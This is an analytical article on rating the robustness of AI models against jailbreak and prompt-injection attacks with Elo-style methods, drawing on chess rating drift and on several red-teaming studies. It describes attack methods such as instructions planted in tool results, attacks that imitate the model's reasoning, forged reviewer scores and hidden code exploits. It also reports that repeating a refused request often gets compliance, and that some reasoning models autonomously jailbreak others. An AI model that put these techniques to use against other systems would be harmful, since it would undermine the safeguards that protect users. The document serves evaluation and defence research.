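An Elo update gives one player the points that it takes from the other, provided both have the same step size K. Matches alone therefore can't change the average rating of a fixed group. Take a pool with equal numbers of attackers and defenders, and suppose we could also measure strength on a scale that never moves:

| | True strength of attackers and defenders | Attack success rate | Their ratings |
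|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1400 and 1500 | 36% | 1400 and 1500 |
| Both sides improve by 200 | 1600 and 1700 | 36% | 1400 and 1500 |
| Only the attackers improve by 200 | 1600 and 1500 | 64% | 1500 and 1400 |

When both sides improve equally, their results and ratings stay the same. An attacker still at the original level would now succeed only 15% of the time, but no attackers at that level remain in the matches. When only the attackers improve, the defenders' ratings fall by 100 points even though the defenders haven't changed, because each update divides the change in the rating gap equally between the two sides.

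The total number of points changes when players join or leave. Suppose 100 players average 1500, and ten newcomers of the same strength start at 1200. The average for all 110 is now 1473. Once the ratings settle, everyone has about that rating, so each established player has lost about 27 points without getting worse, which is called deflation. Players who join with too many points cause inflation in the same way. A player who starts at 1200, climbs to 1500 and retires takes 300 of other players' points out of the pool.

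Unequal step sizes (K) also change the sum of the players' ratings. If a novice with K = 32 beats an equally rated veteran with K = 16, the novice gains 16 points and the veteran loses 8.

Refitting a Bradley–Terry model to the whole record avoids these leaks, but the scale can still shift when new defenders join. For example, a leaderboard might set the average defender's rating at 1000. If ten new defenders join that are 200 points stronger than the ten already listed, the average rating of the old ones falls to 900.

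### What happened to chess ratings

One way to look for drift is to track the ratings of players whose strength should be stable. Glickman, who chaired the US Chess ratings committee from 1992 to 2019, and Ken Sloan plotted the ratings of players aged 35 to 45 during the 1990s. The ratings generally fell, which Glickman's page *US Chess Ratings* presents as possible evidence of deflation. The evidence is not conclusive, because most players in that age group in 1999 had not been in it in 1990, and the later group may have been weaker.

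Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, graded players by their moves instead of their results. They took games between players with nearly equal ratings and had Rybka 3, then a leading chess program, evaluate the available moves in each position. They then fitted a model of how players at each rating choose. A move that is worse than the best one by an amount δ gets the weight

$$y = e^{-(\delta/s)^c},$$

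and the model turns these weights into the probability of each move. A player with a smaller *s* is better at rejecting slightly inferior moves, while *c* describes how consistently the player avoids bad ones. The table shows the fitted values of *s*.

| Elo rating | 1976–79 | 1991–94 | 2006–09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2600 | 0.087 | 0.087 | 0.089 |
| 2500 | 0.091 | 0.092 | 0.093 |
| 2400 | 0.103 | 0.103 | 0.100 |
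| 2300 | 0.116 | 0.117 | 0.111 |

Players with the same rating chose moves about equally well in all three periods. Regan and Haworth conclude that there was little or no rating inflation and, if anything, some deflation. Only two players had ratings above 2700 in the 1970s, compared with thirty or more in most years of the 2000s. On this evidence, the newer players were as strong as their ratings implied.

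The method could still have missed a modest drift. At 2300, the fall in *s* is about half the difference between the 2300 and 2400 groups, which suggests roughly 50 points of deflation. The 2600 group shows a similar shift in the other direction. Regan and Haworth had not yet calculated margins of error.

Over longer periods, ratings based on the quality of a player's moves can differ greatly from ratings based on results against contemporaries. Regan's blog post *Should these quantities be linear* (2023) compares both kinds of rating for Paul Morphy and Wilhelm Steinitz, leading players of the nineteenth century. The statistician Jeff Sonas's project to extend Elo ratings back in time puts both players well over 2700, in line with today's champions. Judged by their moves, the same games rate under 2500. Jailbreak contests produce only ratings based on results. A judge can decide whether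 a reply broke the rules, but that decision doesn't show how strong an attack the defender could have withstood.

Ratings below master level have drifted much further. In *Compression and Calculation Improvements*, a report on work for the world chess federation FIDE, Sonas (2024) compared five years of results with the Elo formula's predictions. Players with a 200-point advantage should have scored 76% but scored 68%, the expected score for a gap of about 130 points. Against opponents rated 1400, players rated near 1000 and players rated near 2000 performed as if they were less than 600 points apart.

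Sonas mainly blames the formula for a player's first rating. Players whose first rating was between 1100 and 1199 in 2010–13 gained an average of 22 points in their first 15 games, so their first ratings were probably too low. Their opponents lost points, became underrated, and then took points from others. The number of players rated 2200 or higher stayed between 20,000 and 21,000 in every January list from 2010 to 2024, even though the pool below them grew much larger and included many improving young players.

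Deflation started among low-rated players and reached elite players last, because elite players mostly play each other. Ratings therefore spread further apart as they fell, which made comparisons misleading even between two players on the same day. Luck may explain part of the shortfall, because players who are 200 points ahead on a rating list have, on average, been slightly lucky, so the true gap is smaller. But the shortfall has grown over some fifteen years, and luck would explain that growth only if ratings had also become noisier.

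In March 2024, FIDE gave all players rated between 1000 and 2000 a one-time increase and raised the minimum rating to 1400 (*New rating regulations come into force*, FIDE, 2024). Sonas's formula raises each rating by 40% of its distance from 2000, so 1000 becomes 1400 and 1500 becomes 1700. The change affected about 350,000 players (*FIDE Scraps 400-Point Rule For 2650+ Players, 'Triggered By Nakamura'*, chess.com, 2025). In a chart that ignored it, hundreds of thousands of people would appear to improve suddenly. The blogger vladchess found in *FIDE Ratings Revisited* that rating deflation continued between March 2024 and June 2025.

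A badly chosen rating rule can also let a player gain points without improving. FIDE used to count any rating gap of more than 400 points as exactly 400, so a top grandmaster gained 0.8 points for beating even a far weaker opponent. In October 2025, it dropped this rule for players rated 2650 or higher. In a jailbreak contest with such a rule, a strong defender could keep raising its rating just by beating beginners.

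### The Red Queen problem

Researchers in competitive co-evolution, where two populations of programs each adapt to the other, call this difficulty the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who must keep running to stay in the same place. If the current attackers' success rate against the current defenders stays constant, both sides may be improving, neither may be, or they may be cycling through the same strategies.

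Here is an invented training run with three successive versions of each side. Suppose both sides improve by 200 Elo points from one version to the next:

| | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 36% | 15% | 5% |
| Attacker 2 | 64% | 36% | 15% |
| Attacker 3 | 85% | 64% | 36% |

Now suppose that each new defender fixes the latest weakness but reopens an older one:

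| | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 36% | 5% | 85% |
| Attacker 2 | 85% | 36% | 5% |
| Attacker 3 | 5% | 85% | 36% |

A training log records only how each attacker does against the defender from the same point in training. Those results are on the diagonal of each table, and all of them are 36% in both tables. The first table is additive and gives every version a meaningful rating. In the second, all three defenders have the same average and would get the same rating.

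In 1995, Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed saving the best individual from each generation and testing later ones against these ancestors. Other researchers extended the idea to a tournament between all saved versions of both sides. In the resulting cross-play matrix, results in the same row are comparable because they share an attacker, and results in the same column because they share a defender, but two results on the diagonal share neither. AlphaStar's league kept its frozen players for a related reason, to stop new agents from forgetting how to beat old ones.

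Simione and Nolfi (2019) distinguish three kinds of progress. A player makes local progress if it gets better against its current opponents, historical progress if it gets better against old ones, and global progress if it gets better against new ones. They report that earlier competitive experiments had shown no long-term global progress. Most had ended in cycles, with populations repeatedly abandoning and rediscovering similar strategies.

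Matches between saved versions can show progress against current opponents (local) and past ones (historical), but not against all possible opponents (global). In the nine-round Go experiment, for instance, the final defender held off its old attackers but not a new one. Training against an archive of old champions has even produced players that lose to others trained without an archive. Ratings from a self-play run can't show global progress either, as *Alpha-Kitten* showed with its card-game agents.

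Complete tables also require many matches. With 20 saved versions on each side and 100 matches per pairing, a table takes 40,000, and adding one version to each side takes another 4,100. Raj and Deb (2026), in *Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution*, propose this kind of cross-play between populations of jailbreakers and guardrails. They have not yet tried it on language models. Because every match requires calls to a language model, they expect to have to sample opponents or replace some matches with something that takes less compute.

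Saving past failures takes fewer resources than saving past opponents. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains one language model both to attack and to defend, and stores the attack prompts that succeeded. Training returns most often to prompts that still work or have seldom been reused. However, the system deletes a prompt once the model handles it well. If the model later loses that defence, training won't expose the weakness until the attacking side finds it again.

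### Anchors and how they wear out

An anchor is an unchanging player whose rating the organiser fixes in advance. Suppose a saved attack program has a fixed rating of 1400. If it breaks this year's defenders 36% of the time and next year's 15% of the time, the defenders have gained 200 points. The anchor makes this improvement visible in the ratings, where it was hidden when attackers and defenders improved together.

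Anchors become less useful for measuring ratings as the other players improve. An attacker rated 800 points below a defender succeeds in 1% of matches, and one rated 1,000 points below succeeds in 0.3%. In 100 matches, either attacker will usually succeed once or not at all, so the results do little to show which rating is right.

An example comes from OpenAI's work on prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something a model reads, such as an email or a web page. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) reran attacks that people had written for a 2025 competition. After the researchers corrected a grading error, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had resisted every attack. The attacks can therefore no longer serve as an anchor for distinguishing GPT-5.6 from a more robust model, even though OpenAI had kept them out of training.

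Training on an anchor is worse, because the rating then rises faster than robustness. For example, if ratings had been anchored to the original ring-capturing adversary, KataGo's developers would have appeared to have solved the problem, but retraining the adversary showed that they had not.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red, an automated attacker it built for this purpose. One kind of attack imitates the model's reasoning so that the model treats planted text as its own. GPT-5.1 resisted these attacks 5.2% of the time and GPT-5.6 resisted them 95.9% of the time, a gain of about 1,050 Elo points. On scenarios and classes of attack held out of training, GPT-5.6's resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89%. These tests differ in difficulty, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on an attack, but an organiser who anchored ratings to the imitated-reasoning attacks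 would make GPT-5.6 look much more robust than it does on the held-out tests.

An attacker model with frozen weights can still adapt its attacks, so it should remain a useful test for longer than a fixed list of prompts. Wallace and colleagues ran GPT-Red against successive OpenAI models from GPT-5.3 onwards, and its success rate fell steadily, to below 4% for GPT-5.6. But GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from GPT-Red, and earlier models had trained on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors, so tests with an attacker from outside OpenAI might show a smaller improvement.

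Organisers can replace an anchor before it becomes useless, provided the old and new anchors face some of the same defenders. Testing the new anchor on old defenders also helps, because the old anchor still breaks them often enough for a useful comparison. If a company has withdrawn its old defenders, only its current ones can link the two anchors.

### How GPT-Red trained and what its cross-play found

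Each episode of GPT-Red's training begins with an ordinary task, such as searching files or writing code, and a harmful goal, such as sending private data to an outside address. GPT-Red can change one tool result or a small set of files. It tests draft attacks on the defender and revises them based on the results before submitting a final attack. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules of the exercise.

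The defender then carries out its task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if it achieves the harmful goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and completing the task. Both are trained by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. In preliminary experiments with a single defender, the attackers often settled on one narrow kind of attack, so Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red against many defenders. The final run took about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning of its recent main models.

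To study progress, Wallace and colleagues ran smaller experiments in which an attacker tried to make a defender disobey higher-priority instructions. During training, the attacker's success rate rose when it found a new method and dipped when the defender learned to stop it. When they played saved versions (checkpoints) of the two sides against each other, later attackers were "nearly monotonically better at breaking all defender checkpoints", which suggests that the attackers were improving and not just going through a cycle. Attackers trained against a fixed defender did better against that defender but worse against others.

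This is good evidence for a single ranking of the attackers but weaker evidence for a single ranking of the defenders, because the attackers can have a consistent order even when the defenders don't. Suppose an early attacker breaks defender A 10% of the time and defender B 30% of the time, and a later attacker breaks A 60% of the time and B 50% of the time. The later attacker is better against both, but which defender is safer depends on the attacker.

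Two other results from the study give more direct evidence about defenders. Their average resistance to attack in separate tests rose fairly steadily during self-play. Attacks saved from GPT-Red's training worked up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models as on later ones. Both suggest that newer defenders were generally more robust, although an average could hide some reversals.

In a separate early run, the attacker faced nine frozen defenders. Wallace and colleagues took attacks that had broken one defender and tried them on the other eight, where they did not always work. This is consistent with the attackers' steady progress, because a good attacker can write a different attack for each defender. A rating is therefore more likely to predict the results of adaptive attackers than those of individual prompts.

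Some of the failures may also reflect how the researchers selected the attacks. Suppose an attack works half the time on every defender. If researchers save it because it happened to succeed against defender 3, it will look tailored to defender 3 when it fails half the time elsewhere. Repeating each attack on its original target would separate this effect from real specialisation.

### FORK's choice of opponents

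*FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) trains a guardrail, a language model that approves or rejects each action an AI agent proposes. The guardrail can explain its rejections, which helps the agent finish a legitimate task but may also help an attacker. The attacker in this experiment reads every explanation and adapts.

In FORK, the attacker and the guardrail each build up written advice from their successes and failures, while the models' weights stay fixed. Training began with guardrail D0 and alternated between the two sides, producing attackers A1, A3, A5 and A7 and guardrails D2, D4, D6 and D8. Each of the 65 training cases pairs a harmful goal with a legitimate one in the same setting, so a guardrail can't do well by rejecting everything. The attacker gets five attempts at each harmful goal.

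FORK keeps every version and uses the cross-play matrix to pick training opponents. If $M_{ij}$ is the success rate of attacker *i* against guardrail *j*, FORK finds the mixture of attackers *x* and the mixture of guardrails *y* that solve

$$\max_x \min_y \; x^{\mathsf T} M y.$$

This is the calculation behind Nash averaging, but FORK uses it to choose opponents rather than to compute scores. Suppose an old attacker breaks two saved guardrails 50% and 20% of the time, and a new attacker breaks them 20% and 40% of the time. The solution gives the old attacker a weight of 40% and the new one 60%, so the next guardrail still trains against the old attacker instead of only the newest. FORK also gives every version a small extra chance of selection and uses at most three opponents per round.

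Man and colleagues then tested this choice on 474 new scenarios with an attacker that FORK had not trained against. The attack success rate was 31.1% with the full method and 36.2% when each side had trained only against the other's latest version. Training against the initial attacker alone gave 35.8%, so training against only the latest attacker had no visible benefit over never updating the attacker. They trained each variant only once, so another run might change the order.

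In the full cross-play matrix, the guardrails improved quickly and then plateaued. The four attackers' average success rate fell from 51.0% against D0 to 36.5% against D2 and 32.7% against D4, drops equivalent to about 100 and 30 Elo points. It stayed between 32.7% and 37.5% against the later guardrails. Agents completed a similar share of legitimate tasks throughout, so the early gains did not come from blocking more of everything.

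Each new attacker still did better than the previous one against the guardrail it had to beat. A3 raised the success rate against D2 from 35.9% to 37.5%, A5 raised it against D4 from 31.2% to 35.9%, and A7 raised it against D6 from 37.5% to 39.1%. But the newest attacker was not the best overall, and attackers did not improve consistently against earlier guardrails. A5 was strongest against D0, D2 and D4, A3 against D6, and A7 against D8.

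This result from FORK is only weak evidence against a single attacker rating, whereas GPT-Red's cross-play supports one. The matrix uses the same cases that both sides trained on, and there are so few that chance could easily change which attacker comes first against a given guardrail. Each case accounts for about 1.5 percentage points, so two of the three attacker improvements amount to a single extra success. The fall in average success from D0 to D4 is larger and gives some support to a single ranking of the early guardrails.

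The scale of training may explain much of the difference between the studies. OpenAI changed the models' weights through extensive reinforcement learning, while FORK made four rounds of edits to written advice. If later versions are much stronger overall, they should win almost everywhere despite their different specialities. Among FORK's later guardrails, average success rates differ by less than 40 Elo points, so a small speciality or a little luck can change the order. Man and colleagues chose D4 for deployment instead of D8, the newest version, because D4 had the lowest average success rate and the lowest worst-case rate (35.9%).

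## Experiments that cross many attackers with many language models

FORK's guardrails were successive versions of one system. A leaderboard has to compare unrelated models from different companies, which may differ in their specific weaknesses as well as their overall strength. A few experiments have set many such models against one another, which is a better test of whether one rating for each attacker and defender is enough.

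### Predicting attack success from an exam

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, ran the largest of these experiments. They tested over 600 pairings of 22 open-weight attacker models with 29 defender models. Each attacker tried to make the defender comply with 50 requests from HarmBench, a standard list of harmful requests, using up to four methods. Two methods repeatedly refine prompts based on the defender's replies, one uses persuasion techniques, and one escalates gradually over a conversation. An attack on a request counted as a success if any of about 25 attempts worked, and each pairing's score was its attack success rate under the most successful method.

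Instead of fitting ratings to these results, Panfilov and colleagues measured every model's strength with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from mathematics to law. If the attacker scored $A$ on the exam and the defender scored $T$, the capability gap is

$$\delta = \text{logit}(A) - \text{logit}(T),$$

and they fitted a straight line for each defender:

$$\text{logit}(\text{ASR}) = k\delta + b.$$

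Their median line has a slope *k* of 1.73 and an intercept *b* of −0.79. When attacker and defender have the same exam score, the gap is zero and the predicted success rate is 31%. An attacker that scored 60% should succeed 65% of the time against a defender that scored 40%, but only 8% of the time against one that scored 80%.

With one slope and one intercept for everybody, this is the two-sided rating model. Rearranging the line gives

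$$L_{ij} = \underbrace{k\,\text{logit}(A_i)}_{a_i} - \underbrace{\big(k\,\text{logit}(T_j) - b\big)}_{d_j},$$

where the first term depends only on the attacker and the second only on the defender. One unit of log-odds on the exam is worth about 300 Elo points in the contest. The difference from Elo is that the strengths come from outside the matches. A defender's exam-based rating therefore can't change because somebody altered the match schedule or added near-copies of an attack, and it exists before anyone has attacked the model. The drawback is that it leaves out any part of robustness that doesn't go with exam performance.

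For most of the models, attackers' average success rose almost in a straight line with their exam scores, and the highest success rate against a defender fell as the defender's score rose. The best evidence is that a curve based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models closely matched the success rates against newer reasoning models from OpenAI and Google, which played no part in the fitting. But all of those newer models had scored higher than every attacker, so this test covered only one end of the curve.

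The height of the curve is less certain than its shape. Panfilov and colleagues also list a separate fit for each defender, and the median intercept of those fits is about +1.2 without the same four outliers. That would make the success rate at equal capability 77%, not 31%. The two figures can't both describe the same results, so neither is safe as a forecast.

The curve also depends on the attack method and the harmful requests used. The stronger attack methods made it steeper and moved it in the attackers' favour. Switching to ClearHarm, a second list of requests on which every attacker did better, had both effects too. A steeper curve puts the same models further apart in Elo points.

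### Where the exam misleads

Llama 3 8B and the three sizes of Llama 2, all early models from Meta, were far more robust than their exam scores implied. Llama 2 7B scored 21% on the exam, and Vicuna 7B, which other researchers made from Llama 2 with little safety training, scored 22%. The fits for individual defenders predict that an attacker as capable as its defender would break Vicuna 7B 54% of the time and Llama 2 7B under 2% of the time, a difference of about 750 Elo points.

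Panfilov and colleagues suggest that Llama 2's robustness came from safety training that also made it refuse some harmless requests, and that Meta had trained Llama 3 8B on attacks. Later Llama models returned to the general trend. The exam may therefore predict robustness mainly because companies that build more capable models also tend to do more safety training. If so, it would not predict robustness well for models from a company that did much more or less safety training than its competitors.

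General knowledge can also be a poor guide to attacking skill. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models by rewarding them for breaking OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In conversations of up to five turns, the 7-billion-parameter model's success rate on HarmBench rose from 37% to 84.5%, and the 14-billion-parameter model's from 60% to 91%. These gains correspond to about 390 and 330 Elo points, and presumably wouldn't show up in an exam in law or chemistry.

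Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that special training could produce a strong attacker with a low exam score, but point out that earlier attackers of this kind often did poorly against newer models. Bullwinkel's 14-billion-parameter attacker, however, had success rates of 82% to 88.5% against three models it had not trained on. All three were small, so it is unclear whether such an attacker would also beat a much more capable defender.

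The slopes of the individual fits range from 0.92 to 2.31, and the two-sided model fails when slopes differ, even if the exam measures capability perfectly. For example, the fits for two Qwen2.5 models cross. An attacker that scored 20% on the exam should break the 14-billion-parameter model 39% of the time and the 32-billion-parameter model 32% of the time. For an attacker that scored 60%, the figures are 88% and 97%. The larger model is safer against weak attackers but less safe against strong ones, so neither is more robust against every attacker. Some of the variation in slopes may be noise, because each success rate comes from only 50 requests.

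The lines also fit the most capable defenders less well. For OpenAI's o3, o3-mini and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the capability gap explained about half of the variation in log-odds between attackers, compared with about four-fifths for the best-fitting defenders.

### Three models in both roles

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) describes a smaller experiment in which every attacker met every defender equally often. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles and also faced itself. In each of the 21 tasks, the defender had an office job, such as reviewing expenses or drafting replies to customers, and the attacker controlled part of what it read. The attacker had up to 15 rounds to make the defender break a stated rule. It saw the defender's earlier replies, but the defender started afresh each round. An automatic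 check of the defender's output decided the winner.

Each pairing played every task five times, for 105 matches per pairing and 945 in all. The table shows how many matches the attacker won. The numbers in brackets are the two-sided model's predictions, newly calculated from the published counts rather than taken from the paper.

| Attacker | Opus 4.6 defending | GPT-5.4 defending | Gemini 2.5 Pro defending |
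|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 15 (12.5) | 16 (14.9) | 22 (25.6) |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 (3.8) | 7 (4.6) | 7 (8.6) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 (8.7) | 7 (10.5) | 24 (18.7) |

As a defender, Opus rates about 35 Elo points above GPT-5.4 and 150 above Gemini. As an attacker, it rates about 70 points above Gemini and 220 above GPT-5.4. If the rating model were true, chance would produce a mismatch at least this large about one time in six, so the table does not clearly contradict it.

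That is weak support, because 105 matches per pairing are too few to rule out large departures from additivity. Opus's lead over Gemini as a defender is 81 points when Opus attacks and 247 when Gemini attacks. The additivity test statistic for those four pairings is 0.96, only 1.6 standard errors from zero.

All three models beat copies of themselves more often than the fit predicts, 46 times in total against a predicted 36. A model might be good at finding its own weak points because it can predict what would persuade it. However, most of the excess comes from Gemini, and a pattern found only after inspecting nine numbers could easily be due to chance. It still deserves a follow-up, because the two-sided formula cannot represent such an effect. If the effect proved real, organisers would have to leave out or limit matches between copies of the same model.

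Opus's 150-point lead over Gemini is also less certain than it would be with 945 independent matches, because matches on the same task tend to end the same way. If every match were independent, the standard error of the lead would be about 45 points. Treating the 21 tasks as a sample from a wider range of office work doubles it to about 90, and the data are then compatible with no lead. Jain and colleagues found no significant difference between Opus and GPT-5.4 even when assuming independent matches.

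### Opposite weaknesses behind similar totals

Two of the 21 tasks gave very different results. In the session-secret task, the defender is a coding assistant that can see a previous user's password and must not reveal it. In the forged-authority task, the defender decides whether to accept a conference paper, and the attacker can insert invented reviewers' scores into the text the defender reads. After seeing large gaps on these tasks in the main experiment, Jain and colleagues repeated both with all three attackers, then again in July 2026 with Opus as the only attacker. The table shows the attackers' wins.

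| Task | Opus 4.6 defending | GPT-5.4 defending | Gemini 2.5 Pro defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session secret, three attackers | 30 of 60 | 6 of 60 | 3 of 60 |
| Session secret, Opus attacking | 38 of 60 | 14 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Forged authority, three attackers | 0 of 60 | 1 of 60 | 26 of 60 |
| Forged authority, Opus attacking | 0 of 60 | 1 of 60 | 47 of 60 |

In the first row, attackers broke Opus 50% of the time and Gemini 5% of the time, a gap of about 510 Elo points in Gemini's favour. Opus did better in the third row, where nobody broke it, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. If Opus's true failure rate were 6%, the top of its 95% confidence interval, Opus would still be about 430 points ahead.

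A rating based on these two tasks together would hide both gaps. In the repeat with three attackers, attackers won 30 of 120 matches against Opus and 29 of 120 against Gemini, so the two models' ratings would be within 10 Elo points of each other. Someone who needed a coding assistant and someone who needed a paper reviewer would both conclude that the choice of model didn't matter.

The three-by-three table doesn't show this reversal because each row combines all 21 tasks. On the session-secret task, all three attackers did better against Opus than against Gemini, so the reversal comes from the defender's task, not the attacker. If each combination of attacking model and task counted as a separate attacker, the table would have 63 rows and the two-sided model would fail badly. Jain and colleagues measured the agreement between the tasks' rankings of the three defenders as 0.13, on a scale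 from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement).

The choice of tasks affects a rating, just as the choice of opponents does. The session-secret task supplied 9 of Opus's 25 losses in the main experiment. Dropping it would raise Opus's lead over GPT-5.4 from 35 points to about 110. Dropping the three tasks on which Gemini did worst relative to Opus would cut Opus's lead over Gemini from 150 points to about 30. Jain and colleagues chose and adjusted their tasks partly by trying them on OpenAI GPT models, and they acknowledge that this may have influenced which weaknesses the tasks exposed.

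The ranking also depends on the rule for deciding who won. The main check looked for forbidden information mostly in particular parts of the defender's output, and ignored some text near refusals. A broader check of the whole output raised the attackers' wins from 25 to 48 against Opus, from 30 to 34 against GPT-5.4, and from 53 to 70 against Gemini. Under the broader check, GPT-5.4 ranks first, about 70 points above Opus. Neither rule is plainly right, because the broader one catches some real leaks that the main check missed but also penalises a defender for repeating something the attacker already knew.

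These ratings also depend on the defenders' instructions and memory. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph telling defenders to distrust later additions that contradicted the main text. Over six tasks with Opus attacking, the number of successful attacks fell from 110 to 70 out of 270. Attacks on Gemini accounted for 31 of the 40 fewer successes. Gemini's rating would rise by about 250 points, compared with about 50 for Opus and 40 for GPT-5.4, and Opus's lead over Gemini would shrink from 280 points to 80. The added paragraph stopped every attack on the forged-authority task but did not change the total number of successes on the session-secret task. In a separate test, letting defenders remember earlier rounds raised their ratings by about 190 points on average.

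Shen and colleagues found an even larger effect when they did the reverse, keeping the defence and changing the model behind it. With the same attacker and the weakest of their defences, none of 30 attacks succeeded on one model, but 21 of 30 succeeded on a more permissive one. A company therefore can't take a filter's rating from tests with someone else's model and apply it to its own.

### Whether good attackers make good defenders

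Panfilov and colleagues found that more capable models were both better attackers and harder targets. But their models ranged from half a billion parameters to leading commercial systems, and most skills improve together over such a wide range. Someone comparing the top few models needs to know whether attack and defense skill are still correlated among models of similar capability.

*CyberDual* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests this in software maintenance. An attacking model hides an exploitable bug in changes to one of 14 widely used open-source libraries and supplies a program that triggers it. A defending model reviews the changes without seeing the program and must repair any dangerous defect. The grader then runs the program on the reviewed code, and the attacker wins if the exploit still works. Neither side can therefore win by writing a convincing report.

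Six models attacked and three reviewed. The attackers produced 1,088 working exploits before review. The three reviewers, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol, also attacked, and each had 210 opportunities to do so. The attack columns below are averages over the three reviewers, calculated from the published counts.

| | Successful attacks | Opportunities refused | Successful attacks, leaving out refusals | Attacks caught as reviewer |
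|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 8.6% | 22% | 11.0% | 85% |
| Opus 4.8 | 7.6% | 15% | 9.0% | 88% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 7.3% | 3% | 7.5% | 91% |

The three models' ranking as reviewers was the reverse of their ranking as attackers. Three models are too few to establish a negative relationship, and the differences in attack success are small enough to be due to chance. But the results support rating each role separately. So do the results of Jain and colleagues, in which Opus 4.6 came first in both roles, while GPT-5.4 was a close second as a defender and a distant last as an attacker.

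The full table lists seven attackers, with the open-weight GLM 5.3 counted twice because it attacked with two sets of software tools. The two-sided model fits the table well. Its largest error was for GLM 5.3 against Sonnet 5, where GLM 5.3 won 36 times and the two-sided model predicted about 30. The fit looks somewhat better than it would with fresh attacks for each reviewer, because all three reviewers faced the same attacks, which removes one source of luck. Even so, these attackers don't seem to specialise much in particular reviewers. One number per side may work best for general-purpose models that each attempt a wide mix of tasks.

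The choice of tools also changed GLM 5.3's results. Against Sonnet 5, it succeeded in 17% of its opportunities with Anthropic's tools and 11% with OpenAI's, a difference of about 80 Elo points.

The ranking of the defenders depended on the kind of work, as it did in the experiment with 21 office tasks. GPT-6-Sol caught more attacks than Sonnet 5 on the 14 libraries. On the code that runs web pages in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, Sonnet 5 caught 93 of 106 attacks and GPT-6-Sol caught 85. With so few attacks, the browser result could be luck, but someone choosing a reviewer for browser code would still have little reason to rely on the library ranking.

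A high catch rate doesn't prove that a reviewer is useful, because Yang and colleagues did not check whether the repaired code still worked or how often reviewers rejected harmless changes. Undoing a whole change didn't count as a catch, but a reviewer could still have raised its catch rate by removing features.

### Attackers that refuse to attack

Most commercial models are trained to refuse harmful requests, and a request to attack another model often looks like one. If the attacker refuses, the defender is credited with a win without having been attacked. Owiredu-Ashley (2026) reports in *ADVERSA* that GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks in preliminary tests. Owiredu-Ashley therefore trained a 70-billion-parameter model to attack without refusing, and used it in 15 conversations with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This attacker still refused three times,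 and all three refusals happened to be in conversations with Gemini, so Gemini faced fewer attacks than its record suggests.

Refusals by the attacker distort ratings more when attacks succeed often. Suppose an attacker refuses half of its matches, whoever the defender is. If it would otherwise break two defenders 4% and 2% of the time, refusals lower those rates to 2% and 1%. The gap between the defenders stays at a little over 120 Elo points, and the attacker's own rating falls instead. If it would otherwise break them 90% and 60% of the time, the rates fall to 45% and 30%, and the gap shrinks from about 310 points to 110. In both cases the defenders look harder to break than they are. Refusals that depend on the task do more damage, because they leave some of the defenders' weaknesses untested.

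Most success rates among the commercial models that Jain and colleagues tested were low, so evenly spread refusals would not have changed the gaps between defenders much. GPT-5.4's poor results as an attacker are harder to interpret, because its 17 wins in 315 matches don't alone show whether it tried and failed or was unwilling to attack. Jain and colleagues warn that human attackers can use strategies that their models would refuse.

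CyberDual's counts do make the separation possible. Sonnet 5 was about 30 Elo points better at attacking than GPT-6-Sol when refused opportunities were included, and about 75 points better when they were left out. Yang and colleagues also repeated refused requests several times with the same wording, and the model often complied. Sonnet 5 explicitly refused 499 of 785 attempts but still submitted an attack for 163 of its 210 opportunities. Refusing would do little to stop a persistent attacker if the model complies on the third or fourth request.

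Some models will attack other models without being persuaded. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) gave written instructions to four reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which then planned and carried out attacks on nine other models without further help. The overall success rate across all pairings was 97.14%. This equals 68 of the 70 harmful requests in the test, so a request may have counted as successful if any pairing succeeded on it. Either way, a total so close to 100% shows that willing attackers are easy to find, but it doesn't show which defender is safer.

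Researchers can also remove an attacker's refusals with further training. Panfilov and colleagues did this to all their attackers with about 1,500 harmful examples, and no attacker's exam score changed by more than four percentage points. This makes the attackers easier to compare, but it doesn't teach them how to attack. In tests by Bullwinkel and colleagues, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model without refusals succeeded on 55% of requests, no better than the original model's 60%, while attack training raised its success to 91%. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had lost its refusals managed only 11.5% with the same kind of conversation. Resisting such attackers is weak evidence that a defender is robust, even though none of them refused to attack.

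Whether to count refusals depends on which adversary the rating is meant to represent. Refusals hinder people who use an ordinary commercial chatbot to write their attacks, so they belong in the attacker's record when the rating represents those people. An adversary who can download an open-weight model and retrain it can avoid refusals, so a defender's rating against that adversary should come from attackers that are both willing and trained. Yang and colleagues publish refusals separately from failed attacks, which lets readers calculate the rating either way.

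## What competitions and public arenas have recorded

Public contests can also include human attackers. The largest one described here recorded about 1.8 million conversations. Contest organisers had to decide what counts as a win and who gets credit for it, and one such decision could move a defender from first place to last.

### RedTeam Arena and Extended Elo

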